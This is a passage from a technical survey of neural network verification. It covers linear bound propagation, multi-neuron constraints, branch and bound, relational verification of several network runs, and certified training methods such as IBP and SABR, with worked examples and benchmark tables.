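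Neurify bounds each unstable ReLU with the same lines as DeepZ and Fast-Lin, but it carries its bounds forward as functions of the inputs. It can therefore return wider intervals than the other two when later neurons reuse the same unstable ReLU.

Back-substitution needs more computation than this small example suggests. A zonotope passes through the network once, although it grows along the way. DeepPoly starts a new backward pass from every layer, and *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) explains that an intermediate convolutional layer typically has orders of magnitude more neurons than the output layer.

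### Intervals inside, linear bounds at the end

CROWN-IBP avoids most of these backward passes by using IBP to compute l and u for all the inner neurons, then running a single back-substitution from the last layer. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced it for certified training, which requires computing bounds at every training step. The name also refers to a training method that gradually shifts from this bound to plain IBP.

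Adding a neuron g = ReLU(s − 3) to the two-neuron network shows what the shortcut loses. Since s never exceeds 2, g is always 0.

- CROWN bounds s by [0, 3], so the input to g lies in [−3, 0]. The ReLU is always off and g is exactly 0.
- IBP bounds s by [0, 4], so the input to g lies in [−3, 1] and g lies in [0, 1].
- CROWN-IBP takes [−3, 1] from IBP and treats the ReLU as unstable, with upper line 0.25·s. Back-substitution then gives g ≤ 0.25(x1 + 2) ≤ 0.75.

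CROWN-IBP recovers the cancellation of x2, but the line it starts from is already too high because the interval for s is too wide.

### Adjusting the slopes

CROWN chooses each lower slope by looking at one neuron's interval, without considering how later layers use that neuron. The smallest area is a reasonable guess, but it can be the wrong choice. An earlier section used z − ReLU(z), with z in [−1, 1], as an example of a skip connection. For an upper bound, the ReLU has a negative coefficient, so the sign rule calls for the lower line:

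z − ReLU(z) ≤ z − αz = (1 − α)z ≤ 1 − α

CROWN's rule picks α = 0 here, and the bound is 1. With α = 1 it would be 0, which is exact.

| Method | Bounds on z − ReLU(z) |
|---|---|
| IBP | [−2, 1] |
| CROWN, with α = 0 | [−1, 1] |
| DeepZ | [−1, 0.5] |
| α-CROWN, with α = 1 | [−1, 0] |
| True range | [−1, 0] |

CROWN is less precise than DeepZ on this expression and more precise on the two-neuron network, so neither method is always better.

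α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. In this example, increasing α by 0.1 lowers the bound by 0.1, so the gradient leads straight to α = 1. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 is sound, so the search can stop at any time. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used this gradient-based tightening to speed up a complete verifier that splits the problem into cases.

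The gradient can also adjust the intermediate bounds. A slope in an early layer affects l and u for later neurons, and a narrower interval lowers the upper line of a later ReLU. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes a version that optimises the intermediate and final bounds together. This version can give tighter bounds than a typical linear programming verifier, which uses all three sides of every triangle but takes l and u as given.

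### What the triangle cannot express

Adjusting the slopes doesn't improve the upper bound of 3 for the two-neuron network. Both ReLUs have positive coefficients, so the bound uses only their upper lines, which have no adjustable slope. Using the complete triangle for each neuron doesn't help either, because it still allows the point h1 = h2 = 1.5 that kept PyRAT's bound at 3.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes CROWN, DeepPoly, DeepZ and similar methods as quick, greedy ways to solve a linear program built from these single-neuron relaxations. A later section covers the proven limits of this linear program.

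Zelazny and colleagues trace the loss to the gaps between each ReLU and its upper line. The gap for h1 is zero only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the gap for h2 only at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the two are never zero at the same input. Their sum is always at least 1. Subtracting 1 from the upper bound on s gives s ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, the same exact bound that DeepZ would reach if it related its two error symbols.

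Their method, DeepMIP, does this at each layer during back-substitution. It uses an exact solver to find the smallest possible total gap, then subtracts that gap from the bound. Each problem involves only one layer of ReLUs, so it is much easier than verifying the whole network. In the experiments, they used a version that needs less computation because it calls the solver only for the layer nearest the input. On four digit classifiers with five or eight hidden layers, this version proved 2,378 of 3,829 robustness queries, compared with 1,087 for their own implementation of α-CROWN, and took about 5.6 times as long. Both used the same back-substitution code, so the difference measures the benefit of treating ReLUs together. Other methods obtain that benefit by adding constraints on several neurons at once.

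### Fresh variables

Methods that carry bounds forward can recover some lost relations by giving an unstable ReLU its own variable. Li and colleagues do this for every unstable ReLU. In the example where p and q both equal h, p and q become the same variable, so p − q is exactly 0.

The new variable is bounded only by the interval [0, u], so it no longer depends on the inputs. In the two-neuron network, h1 and h2 become unrelated variables in [0, 2], and the bound on s goes back to [0, 4]. Li and colleagues prove that boxes with this technique are more precise than zonotopes for fully connected networks, but the zonotopes in their proof also reset unstable ReLUs to intervals. So the result doesn't apply to DeepZ, which gives an upper bound of 3 in the two-neuron example.

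Fresh variables therefore help with some neurons and hurt with others. In *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) present DPNeurifyFV, a verifier based on Neurify, with an added heuristic for choosing fresh variables. According to Rossetti (2026), in *Why Intervals Break*, the heuristic determines how many variables each layer gets and which neurons get them. DPNeurifyFV also splits the input region into smaller parts, and it targets networks with few inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu. Kern and colleagues report that it ran faster on these networks than the leading tools of the time.

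### Cutting the input along a slanted line

Splitting the input region makes linear bounds tighter because fewer ReLUs are unstable on each part. Most tools that split inputs halve the range of one input at a time, so every part is a box. But the boundary where a ReLU switches on is usually slanted, and the ReLU stays unstable on any box the boundary crosses.

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, presented at the DATE conference, cut along that boundary instead. Their example is

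x + ReLU(y − x)

with x and y in [0, 1]. It equals the larger of x and y, so its true range is [0, 1]. IBP gives [0, 2], and Neurify's lines give [0, 1.5]. Suppose a tool tries to prove that the output never exceeds 1 by repeatedly halving the range of x and keeping the upper half. If y still ranges over [0, 1], the upper bound after n halvings is

1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1)

This gets closer to 1 but never reaches it. The example is hard because the goal leaves no margin. Ordinary splitting would eventually prove that the output stays below 1.01.

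Splitting the input region once, along y = x, solves the problem. The output is y where y is at least x, because the ReLU is on, and x elsewhere, because the ReLU is off, so it never exceeds 1.

Symbolic propagation requires a box as its input, not a triangle. The tool, DCut, therefore rotates the coordinates so that one new axis is proportional to y − x and the cut runs parallel to a side of the new box. That box also contains points outside the original square, so the first bound in the new coordinates is still 1.5. But this analysis establishes that the ReLU is on, and DCut keeps that fact when it repeats the analysis in the old coordinates, where the bound falls to 1.

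In deeper layers, a neuron's input has separate lower and upper linear bounds. DCut then creates up to three parts: one where the lower bound is at least 0, one where the upper bound is at most 0, and one where the input's sign remains undecided. It needs a solver to find the new ranges, but the linear programs involve only the network's inputs and the cuts made so far.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. DCut needed fewer parts in 93.53% of the cases. In one case it finished with 17,532 verified parts, compared with 621,592 for ReluVal, and in another with 64, compared with 33,000. Some of this advantage may come from Neurify's tighter lines, which DCut also uses, rather than from the slanted cuts. DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the cases, which Hjort and Rezine attribute to time spent in the solver.

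## Joint constraints on several neurons, curved sets and case splitting

The output s = h1 + h2 of the two-neuron network from the first section never exceeds 2. Linear bounds on single neurons give an upper bound of 3 because they still allow the impossible point h1 = h2 = 1.5. To close gaps like this one, a verifier can constrain neurons jointly or divide the problem into cases that are easier to bound. For curved functions, it can also use sets with curved sides.

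### Constraints on groups of neurons

The missing constraint in the example is h1 + h2 ≤ 2. The 2019 method k-ReLU finds constraints of this kind for a group of k unstable ReLUs in the same layer.

1. Bound the sums and differences of the group's inputs, as well as each input, with an existing method such as DeepPoly.
2. Divide the resulting polyhedron by the sign of each input. This gives up to 2^k pieces, and every ReLU in the group is linear on each piece.
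3. Compute the convex hull of all the pieces, using 2k variables for the group's inputs and outputs.
4. Add the faces of the hull as constraints to a linear program for the network.

Let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 be the inputs to the two ReLUs. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2 both lie in [−2, 2], step 1 recovers the diamond that IBP replaces with a square. The case check in the first section shows that every piece satisfies h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so the hull does too. The resulting bounds on s, [0, 2], are exact and prove that s < 2.5.

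Treating neurons jointly helps only if the verifier already has some information about how their inputs depend on each other, so step 1 matters as much as the hull. If step 1 gave only the separate ranges [−2, 2] for z1 and z2, the hull would consist of the two single-neuron triangles with no constraint linking them, and the upper bound would go back to 3.

Larger groups quickly become slow to analyze, because the number of pieces doubles with each neuron and exact hulls are hard to compute in many dimensions. The number of possible groups also grows, from 4,950 pairs to 161,700 triples in a layer with 100 unstable ReLUs. PRIMA, a 2022 successor to k-ReLU, replaces the exact hull with a slightly larger polyhedron, which keeps the result sound. It also limits how many neurons two groups may share. If two triples can share at most one neuron, each pair appears in at most one triple, so the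 4,950 pairs allow at most 1,650 triples.

These constraints still describe convex sets, so they can't rule out that ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) are both positive. A later section covers the proof that multi-neuron relaxations are incomplete.

### Cutting planes

GCP-CROWN, also from 2022, takes its joint constraints from integer programming. An exact encoding gives each unstable ReLU a variable p that equals 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. A linear program lets p take fractional values, which makes it easier to solve but admits impossible points, such as h1 = h2 = 1.5 with p = 0.75 for both neurons in the example. A *cutting plane*, such as h1 + h2 ≤ 2, is a linear inequality that holds for every whole-number solution but excludes some of the fractional ones. Other cutting planes can involve the variables p, or neurons from different layers, so they can express relations that constraints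 on a group within one layer miss.

Integer programming solvers generate cutting planes as part of their own search. GCP-CROWN collects them and adds them to its linear bounds through multipliers, as PyRAT does with its constraints, without solving a large linear program each time. For any multiplier m of at least 0,

s ≤ s + m(2 − h1 − h2)

Back-substitution turns the right-hand side into an upper bound of 3 − m for m between 0 and 1. With m = 1 the bound is exactly 2, and a larger m loosens it again. GCP-CROWN adjusts the multipliers by gradient steps. The extra precision requires solver time to find the cuts and optimisation time to tune a multiplier for each one.

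### Polynomial zonotopes

Linear constraints suit ReLUs, whose graphs consist of straight pieces. Products, sigmoids and softmax have curved graphs. A *polynomial zonotope* can follow them because it allows products and powers of noise symbols. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, define it as the set of points

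c + Σ_i m_i(α)·g_i + Σ_j β_j·q_j

Each m_i(α) is a product of powers of the shared factors α, such as α1·α2 or α1². The vectors g_i and q_j are weights, and the β_j are independent error symbols. Every α and β ranges over [−1, 1].

For x in [0, 1], let x = 0.5 + 0.5α. A polynomial zonotope represents the product x(1 − x) as 0.25 − 0.25α², which gives the exact range [0, 0.25]. An ordinary zonotope can give the same range, but it has to replace α² with a new error symbol, so it loses the product's dependence on x. This matters if a later step adds x². The sum x(1 − x) + x² equals x, so it lies in [0, 1]. In a polynomial zonotope the α² terms cancel and the result is exact. A zonotope that uses a separate error symbol for each product gives [−0.25, 1.25].

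An exact description of a set doesn't always lead to exact bounds. Miné's average from an earlier section, T = X·Y − X·Z + Z, is a polynomial, so a polynomial zonotope represents it without error. But a verifier that bounds each term separately gets [−0.1, 0.25], while the true range is [0, 0.2]. Finding the true range means optimising a polynomial over a box, which is hard in general.

A sigmoid isn't a polynomial, so the analysis replaces it with one and adds the largest possible error. Most existing tools use a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function closely at the middle of the input interval. The sigmoid's Taylor series around 0 converges only within π of 0. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev interpolation, which fits the polynomial to the entire interval. The sigmoid only takes values between 0 and 1, but on [−4, 4] the largest error of a degree-10 Taylor polynomial is 3.46,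 compared with 0.00044 for Chebyshev. At degree 32, the Taylor error grows to about 700.

The benefit is smaller for complete sets and networks. In one softmax example, the area of the enclosure in a two-dimensional view was 6.3 times the true area with linear relaxation, 3.6 times with degree-8 Taylor polynomials and 1.3 times with degree-8 Chebyshev polynomials. A second test measured how far three logits could vary while the method could still prove which class wins. The exact radius is 0.750, and interval arithmetic certifies 0.456.

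| Degree of the polynomial | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 0.576 | 0.614 |
| 4 | 0.610 | 0.622 |
| 8 | 0.612 | 0.613 |

Linear relations account for most of the improvement over intervals. Raising the degree of the approximation adds little because the polynomial zonotopes in this test keep only terms up to total degree 3.

Xie and Alanwar also test a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons. The perturbations brighten or darken all pixels together by up to 0.30 and change the contrast by up to 30%. When only the contrast changes, the Chebyshev method certifies the full range on 58 of 60 digits, the Taylor method on 52, and interval arithmetic on none. Interval arithmetic does worse partly because of how it describes the inputs. Two shared factors describe the whole family of images, but a box around the family lets every pixel vary independently, so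 it includes many images outside the family, some of which the network may misclassify. Independent noise on every pixel would need 784 factors, which the method's dense representation isn't designed to handle.

On ReLU networks, Chebyshev polynomials gave no improvement over Taylor polynomials. Even on tanh networks, dividing the input region can help more than changing the polynomial. For a three-hidden-layer classifier of points in the plane, Taylor polynomials left 24.7% of the plane uncertified at ε = 0.12, and Chebyshev polynomials left 23.6%. Dividing each region in two lowered the Taylor figure to 22.1% but took twice as much computation.

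### Splitting a ReLU into two cases

*Branch and bound* divides a problem into cases, bounds each one, and divides again wherever the bound is too loose. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for ReLU networks. The verifier first bounds the original problem. If it can't prove the property, it runs the network on the suspected counterexample. If the network behaves correctly there, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation. The verifier stops when it has proved every case or found a real counterexample.

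The upper bounds for the two-neuron network develop as follows.

| Case | Linear upper bound on s | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |

Splitting on h1 alone doesn't improve the overall bound, because the bound for the case z1 ≥ 0 is still 3. Splitting that case on h2 gives the exact bound of 2, so the proof needs three final cases.

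The number of cases can double with every split ReLU, so twenty unstable ReLUs can produce about a million cases and fifty can produce about 10^15. A verifier therefore tries to choose the splits that improve the bound most. BaBSR, a common selection rule, estimates the improvement from quantities the verifier has already computed. Each neuron contributes a separate term to the bound, and BaBSR estimates how a split would change that term. This avoids solving every candidate case, but the estimate can be wrong. In the example, each ReLU contributes 1 to the bound through the constant in its upper line, so BaBSR estimates that splitting h1 will improve the bound by 1. In the case z1 ≥ 0, however, the constant disappears but the slope becomes steeper, and the bound stays at 3.

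### Using the split as a constraint

A split also restricts the inputs, but linear bounds don't account for this if they only replace the ReLU with its linear piece. When z1 and z2 are both at least 0, s equals z1 + z2 = 2·x1, so x1 can't be negative and the true lower bound on s is 0. Minimizing 2·x1 over the original input box instead gives −2, which is worse than the 0 that CROWN gives without any split.

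β-CROWN, from 2021, adds each restriction to the bound with its own multiplier. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, explain this as replacing a constrained problem with an unconstrained one, its Lagrangian dual. In this case z1 and z2 are never negative, so for any β1 and β2 of at least 0,

s ≥ 2·x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

With β1 = β2 = 0, the lower bound is −2. With both at 0.5, the right-hand side is x1 and the bound is −1. With both at 1, the terms cancel and the bound is 0. β-CROWN uses gradient steps to adjust both the multipliers and the slopes of the ReLUs it hasn't split, so it can bound many cases quickly without calling a linear programming solver for each.

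### Slicing the input

A verifier can also split the input region and use plain IBP on each part. Cut the range of x2 in the two-neuron network into k equal slices, each 2/k wide. If a slice starts at a, then x1 + x2 is at most 1 + a + 2/k and x1 − x2 is at most 1 − a. Adding these two bounds gives

s ≤ 2 + 2/k

With one slice, this is IBP's original bound of 4. Two slices give 3, the same as CROWN, and five give 2.4, which proves s < 2.5. With enough slices the bound gets as close to 2 as desired, so boxes can recover the lost relation. Slicing x1 instead doesn't help, because the last slice always contains x1 = 1 and allows x2 to reach both 1 and −1, so its bound remains 4.

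The number of boxes needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose we replace x2 with the average of d separate inputs, each in [−1, 1]. The true range of s is still [0, 2]. On any box that reaches x1 = 1, IBP's upper bound is 2 plus the average width of the d intervals, so proving s < 2.5 requires an average width below 0.5. Such a box covers less than 1/4^d of the possible values of the d inputs, so the proof needs more than 4^d boxes, however the verifier places them. That is more than a million boxes for ten inputs and more than 10^472 for 784.

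Splitting ReLUs still takes three cases, because there are only two unstable neurons. Input splitting works better for controllers with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks, while image classifiers usually need ReLU splits.

### One perturbation applied to many images

Case splitting is harder to use on properties that link several runs of a network, because each run has its own unstable ReLUs. For example, a universal perturbation adds the same change δ to every image, and the goal is to prove a lower bound on the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under the worst δ.

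RACoon, the 2024 verifier of Banerjee and Singh, doesn't split into cases. It combines linear bounds from several runs, as described earlier, and tunes their slopes together for the shared perturbation δ. For one pair of digits, Banerjee and Singh first tuned the runs separately and got a lower bound of −0.2 on the larger of the two margins. Combining the same linear bounds through a shared δ raised it to −0.05, which was still too low for a proof. Tuning the runs together made the bound positive, which proves that no single perturbation changes both predictions.

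With k runs there are 2^k − 1 possible groups to tune, so RACoon first removes every image it can verify individually. It then tunes small groups of the images that came closest to verification. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, at ε = 6/255 and with ten images per property, RACoon raised the proven accuracy to 39%, from 17% with the earlier method. That method linked the inputs but used fixed slopes, so some of the gain may come from tuning alone. RACoon took about 7 seconds per property, compared with about 3 for the earlier method.

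RABBit, which Suresh and colleagues also presented in 2024, adds branch and bound in two ways. *Strong bounding* splits ReLUs from several runs in one search, using β-CROWN's multipliers for the splits and RACoon's weights for the runs. This keeps the relation between runs but leaves fewer splits for each one. If a joint search divides three runs equally using 1,000 cases, each run is divided into only about 10 parts, while separate searches with the same total could divide each into about 333. *Strong branching* searches each run separately. It keeps the slopes of a linear bound from RACoon and uses the splits only to improve the constant. A final integer program then combines the results for a shared δ.

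The table shows average proven accuracies from Suresh and colleagues, who used 50 images per property and limited each method to 50 minutes. MN-BaB combines branch and bound with multi-neuron constraints. DiffAI and SABR are training methods that make networks easier to certify.

| Network and ε | α-CROWN | RACoon | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | GCP-CROWN | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training, 1/255 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 62.2% | 55.0% | 61.8% | 65.4% |
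| CIFAR-10, DiffAI, 5/255 | 49.6% | 51.6% | 53.8% | 55.0% | 53.8% | 59.8% |
| MNIST, standard training, 0.07 | 59.4% | 60.6% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| MNIST, SABR, 0.15 | 38.0% | 45.8% | 50.4% | 51.2% | 60.2% | 63.4% |

On the first network, linking the runs without splitting gains nothing over α-CROWN. Splitting without linking gains 16.8 percentage points, and RABBit, which does both, gains another 3.2. Joint constraints within a run give mixed results. Cutting planes help considerably on the SABR network but make little difference elsewhere, and MN-BaB proves less than β-CROWN on both networks with standard training. Within a fixed time limit, a method with tighter bounds can prove less than one that examines more cases.

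### Splitting on the difference between two runs

SABRE, the verifier of Fukuda and colleagues, checks a form of global robustness in which any two inputs in a region that differ by at most ε in each coordinate must give outputs that differ by at most δ. While RABBit splits neurons of individual runs, SABRE splits on the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs.

Suppose the difference between two inputs to a ReLU lies in [−1, 1]. The difference between the outputs then lies between 0 and the input difference, so the possible pairs of input and output differences fill two triangles that meet at (0, 0) and have a total area of 1. RaVeN, an earlier relational verifier, can enclose both triangles in a parallelogram with area 2. SABRE treats negative and positive input differences as separate cases, so each case contains a single triangle and the extra area is removed.

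Even after this split, the input difference doesn't determine the output difference, because any point in the triangle remains possible. SABRE can therefore split on every difference and still have a bound that is too loose, so it is incomplete, as Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge. Splitting every unstable ReLU in both runs, by contrast, leaves only linear functions.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours. Every splitting method first ran RaVeN and then worked on the problems RaVeN had not solved. The last three columns show how many additional problems each method solved. For single-neuron splitting, the table gives the better of two variants on each benchmark.

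| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | Single neurons | Randomly chosen differences | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 44 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 27 | 44 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 8 | 23 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 117 | 9 | 24 | 9 | 33 |

SABRE solved 204 problems beyond RaVeN's 115, leaving 498 unsolved. On ACAS Xu and both MNIST networks, splitting on randomly chosen differences solved more problems than splitting on carefully chosen single neurons, so much of the advantage there comes from splitting on differences rather than from how they are chosen. The choice matters more on GTSRB, where SABRE solved 33 additional problems by choosing differences with an extension of BaBSR, while random choice solved 9. The comparison excluded RABBit because it targets universal perturbations, and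 used one of the single-neuron variants to stand in for its splitting strategy.

The exception is CIFAR-10, where single-neuron splitting solved 16 additional problems and SABRE solved 5 when the two inputs could differ by at most 1/256. At 3/256, single-neuron splitting solved 4 and SABRE solved 8. A small input difference already keeps the differences inside the network small, so splitting them removes less slack. Fukuda and colleagues also point to the larger number of unstable ReLUs in this network, which reduces the effect of each split. Combining both kinds of split might work better, but they leave open how a verifier should decide when to switch.

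## Keeping the box and training the network to suit it

Another approach keeps IBP and changes the network, whereas the methods described so far improve the analysis of a given network. How much precision IBP loses depends on the weights, so the network can be trained toward weights that make the bounds tight. If this succeeds, certifying an input takes about two forward passes, with no noise symbols, back-substitution or case splitting.

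Suppose the two-neuron network from the first section gives x2 an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1:

s = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) + ReLU(x1 − w·x2)

For inputs in [−1, 1], the true maximum of s is 2 for every w, while IBP's upper bound is 2 + 2w. The bound is 4 when w = 1, as before, but falls to 2.4 when w = 0.2, so IBP alone proves s < 2.5. However, lowering w also changes the network's output, which falls from 1 to 0.2 at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.

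### The IBP loss

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. If y_t is the logit of the true class, the loss is

ln(1 + Σ exp(y_i − y_t))

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Gowal and colleagues compute the same loss from worst-case logits, which combine the lower bound for the true class with the upper bounds for all the others. (They first merge the last layer with the logit differences, as described earlier.) The loss rises with every difference y_i − y_t, so this certified loss is at least as large as the loss at any permitted input. IBP consists of matrix products and simple functions, so gradients pass through the bounds to the weights.

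In the example, let s be the logit of the wrong class and let the true class have a constant logit of 2.5.

| w | IBP upper bound on s | Certified loss | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.70 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Training on the certified loss reduces w, which tightens the bound, whereas training on the true worst-case loss would leave w unchanged because w does not affect that loss.

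The full training loss is a weighted sum:

L = κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (certified loss)

The clean loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed image. Gowal and colleagues gradually lower κ from 1 to 1/2, which gave them networks with better clean accuracy. Some other early versions remove the clean loss entirely by the end of training. Gowal and colleagues also slowly raise ε to its target from 0, where the box is a single point and the two losses are equal. They found this slow increase necessary. The target can be larger than the test radius. For example, they trained with ε = 0.2 for tests on handwritten digits at ε = 0.1.

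IBP adds less to training time than adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images found by an attack. On a small digit classifier, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. A certified method based on a linear programming relaxation took 2 minutes.

Gowal and colleagues also ran an exact solver on the trained networks, with a limit of 10 minutes per image, to find out how much precision IBP still lost. The table gives the share of test images that each method failed to certify, including images the network misclassifies.

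| Dataset and ε | IBP | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

In three of the four cases, the solver certified less than one percentage point more than IBP, so even a perfect relational method would have added little. The exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the gap is 5.9 points.

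### Propagation tightness

The solver's results show how often IBP's bounds are good enough for a proof, but not how close they are to the true range. Mao and colleagues measure that closeness with tightness, the ratio of true radius to IBP radius introduced earlier. In the example, tightness is 1/(1 + w), which rises from 0.5 to 1 as w falls from 1 to 0.

For a ReLU network, the local value is computed by removing the neurons that are off at a given input and applying the affine formulas to the rest. This is only an approximation for larger boxes. On a small digit classifier trained with ε = 0.05, the local value differed from the exact one by at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at a radius of 0.1.

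An untrained network has very low tightness. The rough estimate given earlier for two affine layers with random weights and d neurons between them was 1.25/√d. The exact formula that Mao and colleagues derive is

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. With 500 neurons it gives 0.056, so the IBP interval is about 18 times as wide as the true range. In a wide ReLU network the value is about √2 times as high, because roughly half the neurons are off and contribute nothing. For L affine layers, tightness is at most τ(d) to the power L/2 (rounded down), with d the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Six layers of width 500 therefore have a tightness of at most 0.00018. Rescaling the initial weights doesn't help, since it changes both radii by the same factor.

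IBP training raises this value. For networks of affine layers, Mao and colleagues prove that a small gradient step on the part of the loss caused by the box never reduces tightness if the true radius is much less sensitive to the weights than the IBP radius is. The example is an extreme case of this condition, because w affects only the IBP radius. They then measured tightness in four-layer ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the table, PGD stands for adversarial training with projected gradient descent. IBP-R, the 2022 method of De Palma and colleagues, uses interval bounds only as a weak penalty, and its accuracies come from earlier work. SABR is the subject of a later subsection.

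| Method | ε | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

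After adversarial training, the IBP interval at a perturbation radius of 2/255 is about 1,000 times as wide as the true range, but after IBP training it is only 1.25 times as wide. Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, the highest certified accuracy comes from a network with a tightness of only 0.033, certified with a stronger verifier than IBP, while at 8/255 the two tightest networks do best. So a network doesn't need high tightness to be provably robust, but tightness helps when the perturbations are large.

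The effect of depth and width also changes with training. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers at 2/255 and measured the share of *training* images that IBP could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though a deeper network can represent more functions and should fit its training data better. Making the network up to 16 times wider kept increasing the share, with diminishing returns.

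Width matters partly because boxes handle compression badly. Suppose a linear layer compresses data with very many coordinates to k numbers and the next layer restores it. If the data has only k degrees of freedom, the two layers can restore every point exactly. But for randomly oriented data and k = 100, IBP's intervals grow to about 64 times their original width, and even the tightest possible box is about 8 times as wide as the original.

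### What agreeing signs rule out

IBP is exact for two affine layers only if the routes from an input to an output never cancel, and this requirement helps explain the loss of clean accuracy. A network with negative weights can meet it:

a = x1 + 2·x2, b = 3·x1 + x2

y1 = a + b, y2 = −2a − b

Both routes from x1 to y1 are positive, both routes from x1 to y2 are negative, and the same is true for x2. With inputs in [−1, 1], IBP gives y1 a radius of 3 + 4 = 7. This is exact because y1 equals 4·x1 + 3·x2. The radius of 10 for y2 is also exact.

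Suppose the task instead requires y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, so three of the four effects of inputs on outputs are positive and one is negative. Any hidden neuron that receives the inputs with nonzero weights u1 and u2 and feeds the outputs with nonzero weights v1 and v2 makes four contributions, v1u1, v1u2, v2u1 and v2u2. Their product is (v1v2u1u2)², which is positive, so an even number of them are negative. Since only one of the required effects is negative, at least one contribution has the wrong sign and other neurons have to cancel it. IBP then overestimates the radius.

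The network can still compute both outputs exactly under IBP by giving each input its own hidden neuron. But it can't keep the bounds exact while using neurons that combine the two inputs and feed both outputs. Half of the 16 possible sign patterns for two inputs and two outputs have this problem. The limit of 2d − 1 free signs given earlier generalises this argument to d inputs and d outputs, for layers without zero weights. IBP training rarely reaches a tightness of exactly 1, so it discourages such neurons but doesn't rule them out.

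### SABR: a smaller box around an attack

If full IBP training makes networks tighter than they need to be, a weaker version might do better. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) proposes SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), which propagates a small part of the permitted region instead of all of it.

1. Run an attack to find a permitted input with a high loss.
2. Choose a box of radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, as close to that input as possible without leaving the permitted region.
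3. Propagate this small box with IBP and train on its worst-case logits.

With λ = 1 this is IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. In the example, suppose the attack finds x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. With λ = 0.2, the small box has x1 in [0.6, 1] and x2 in [−0.2, 0.2], so the bound on s is 2 + 0.4w. Training still lowers w, but this reduces the bound only a fifth as much as it would with the full box. At w = 1, the bound is 2.4 and the true class already wins.

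Shrinking the input box can reduce the output width more than proportionally because of the ReLUs. Suppose a neuron's input interval is centred on −1. With a radius of 0.5, the neuron stays off and its output has zero width. With a radius of 1.5, the output interval is [0, 0.5], and with a radius of 3 it is [0, 2], so doubling the radius from 1.5 to 3 quadruples the output width. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output radius grows faster than the input radius when negative centres are more common than positive ones, which they observed in trained networks.

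In experiments on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the gradient of the SABR loss was more closely aligned with the gradient of the clean loss than the IBP gradient was, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.56. The SABR network also had more active neurons on ordinary images than the IBP network, 35.9% compared with 26.2%. Over the full permitted region, 3.67% of its neurons were unstable, compared with 1.18% after IBP training and 65.5% after adversarial training. The SABR network is therefore much easier to verify than the adversarially trained one.

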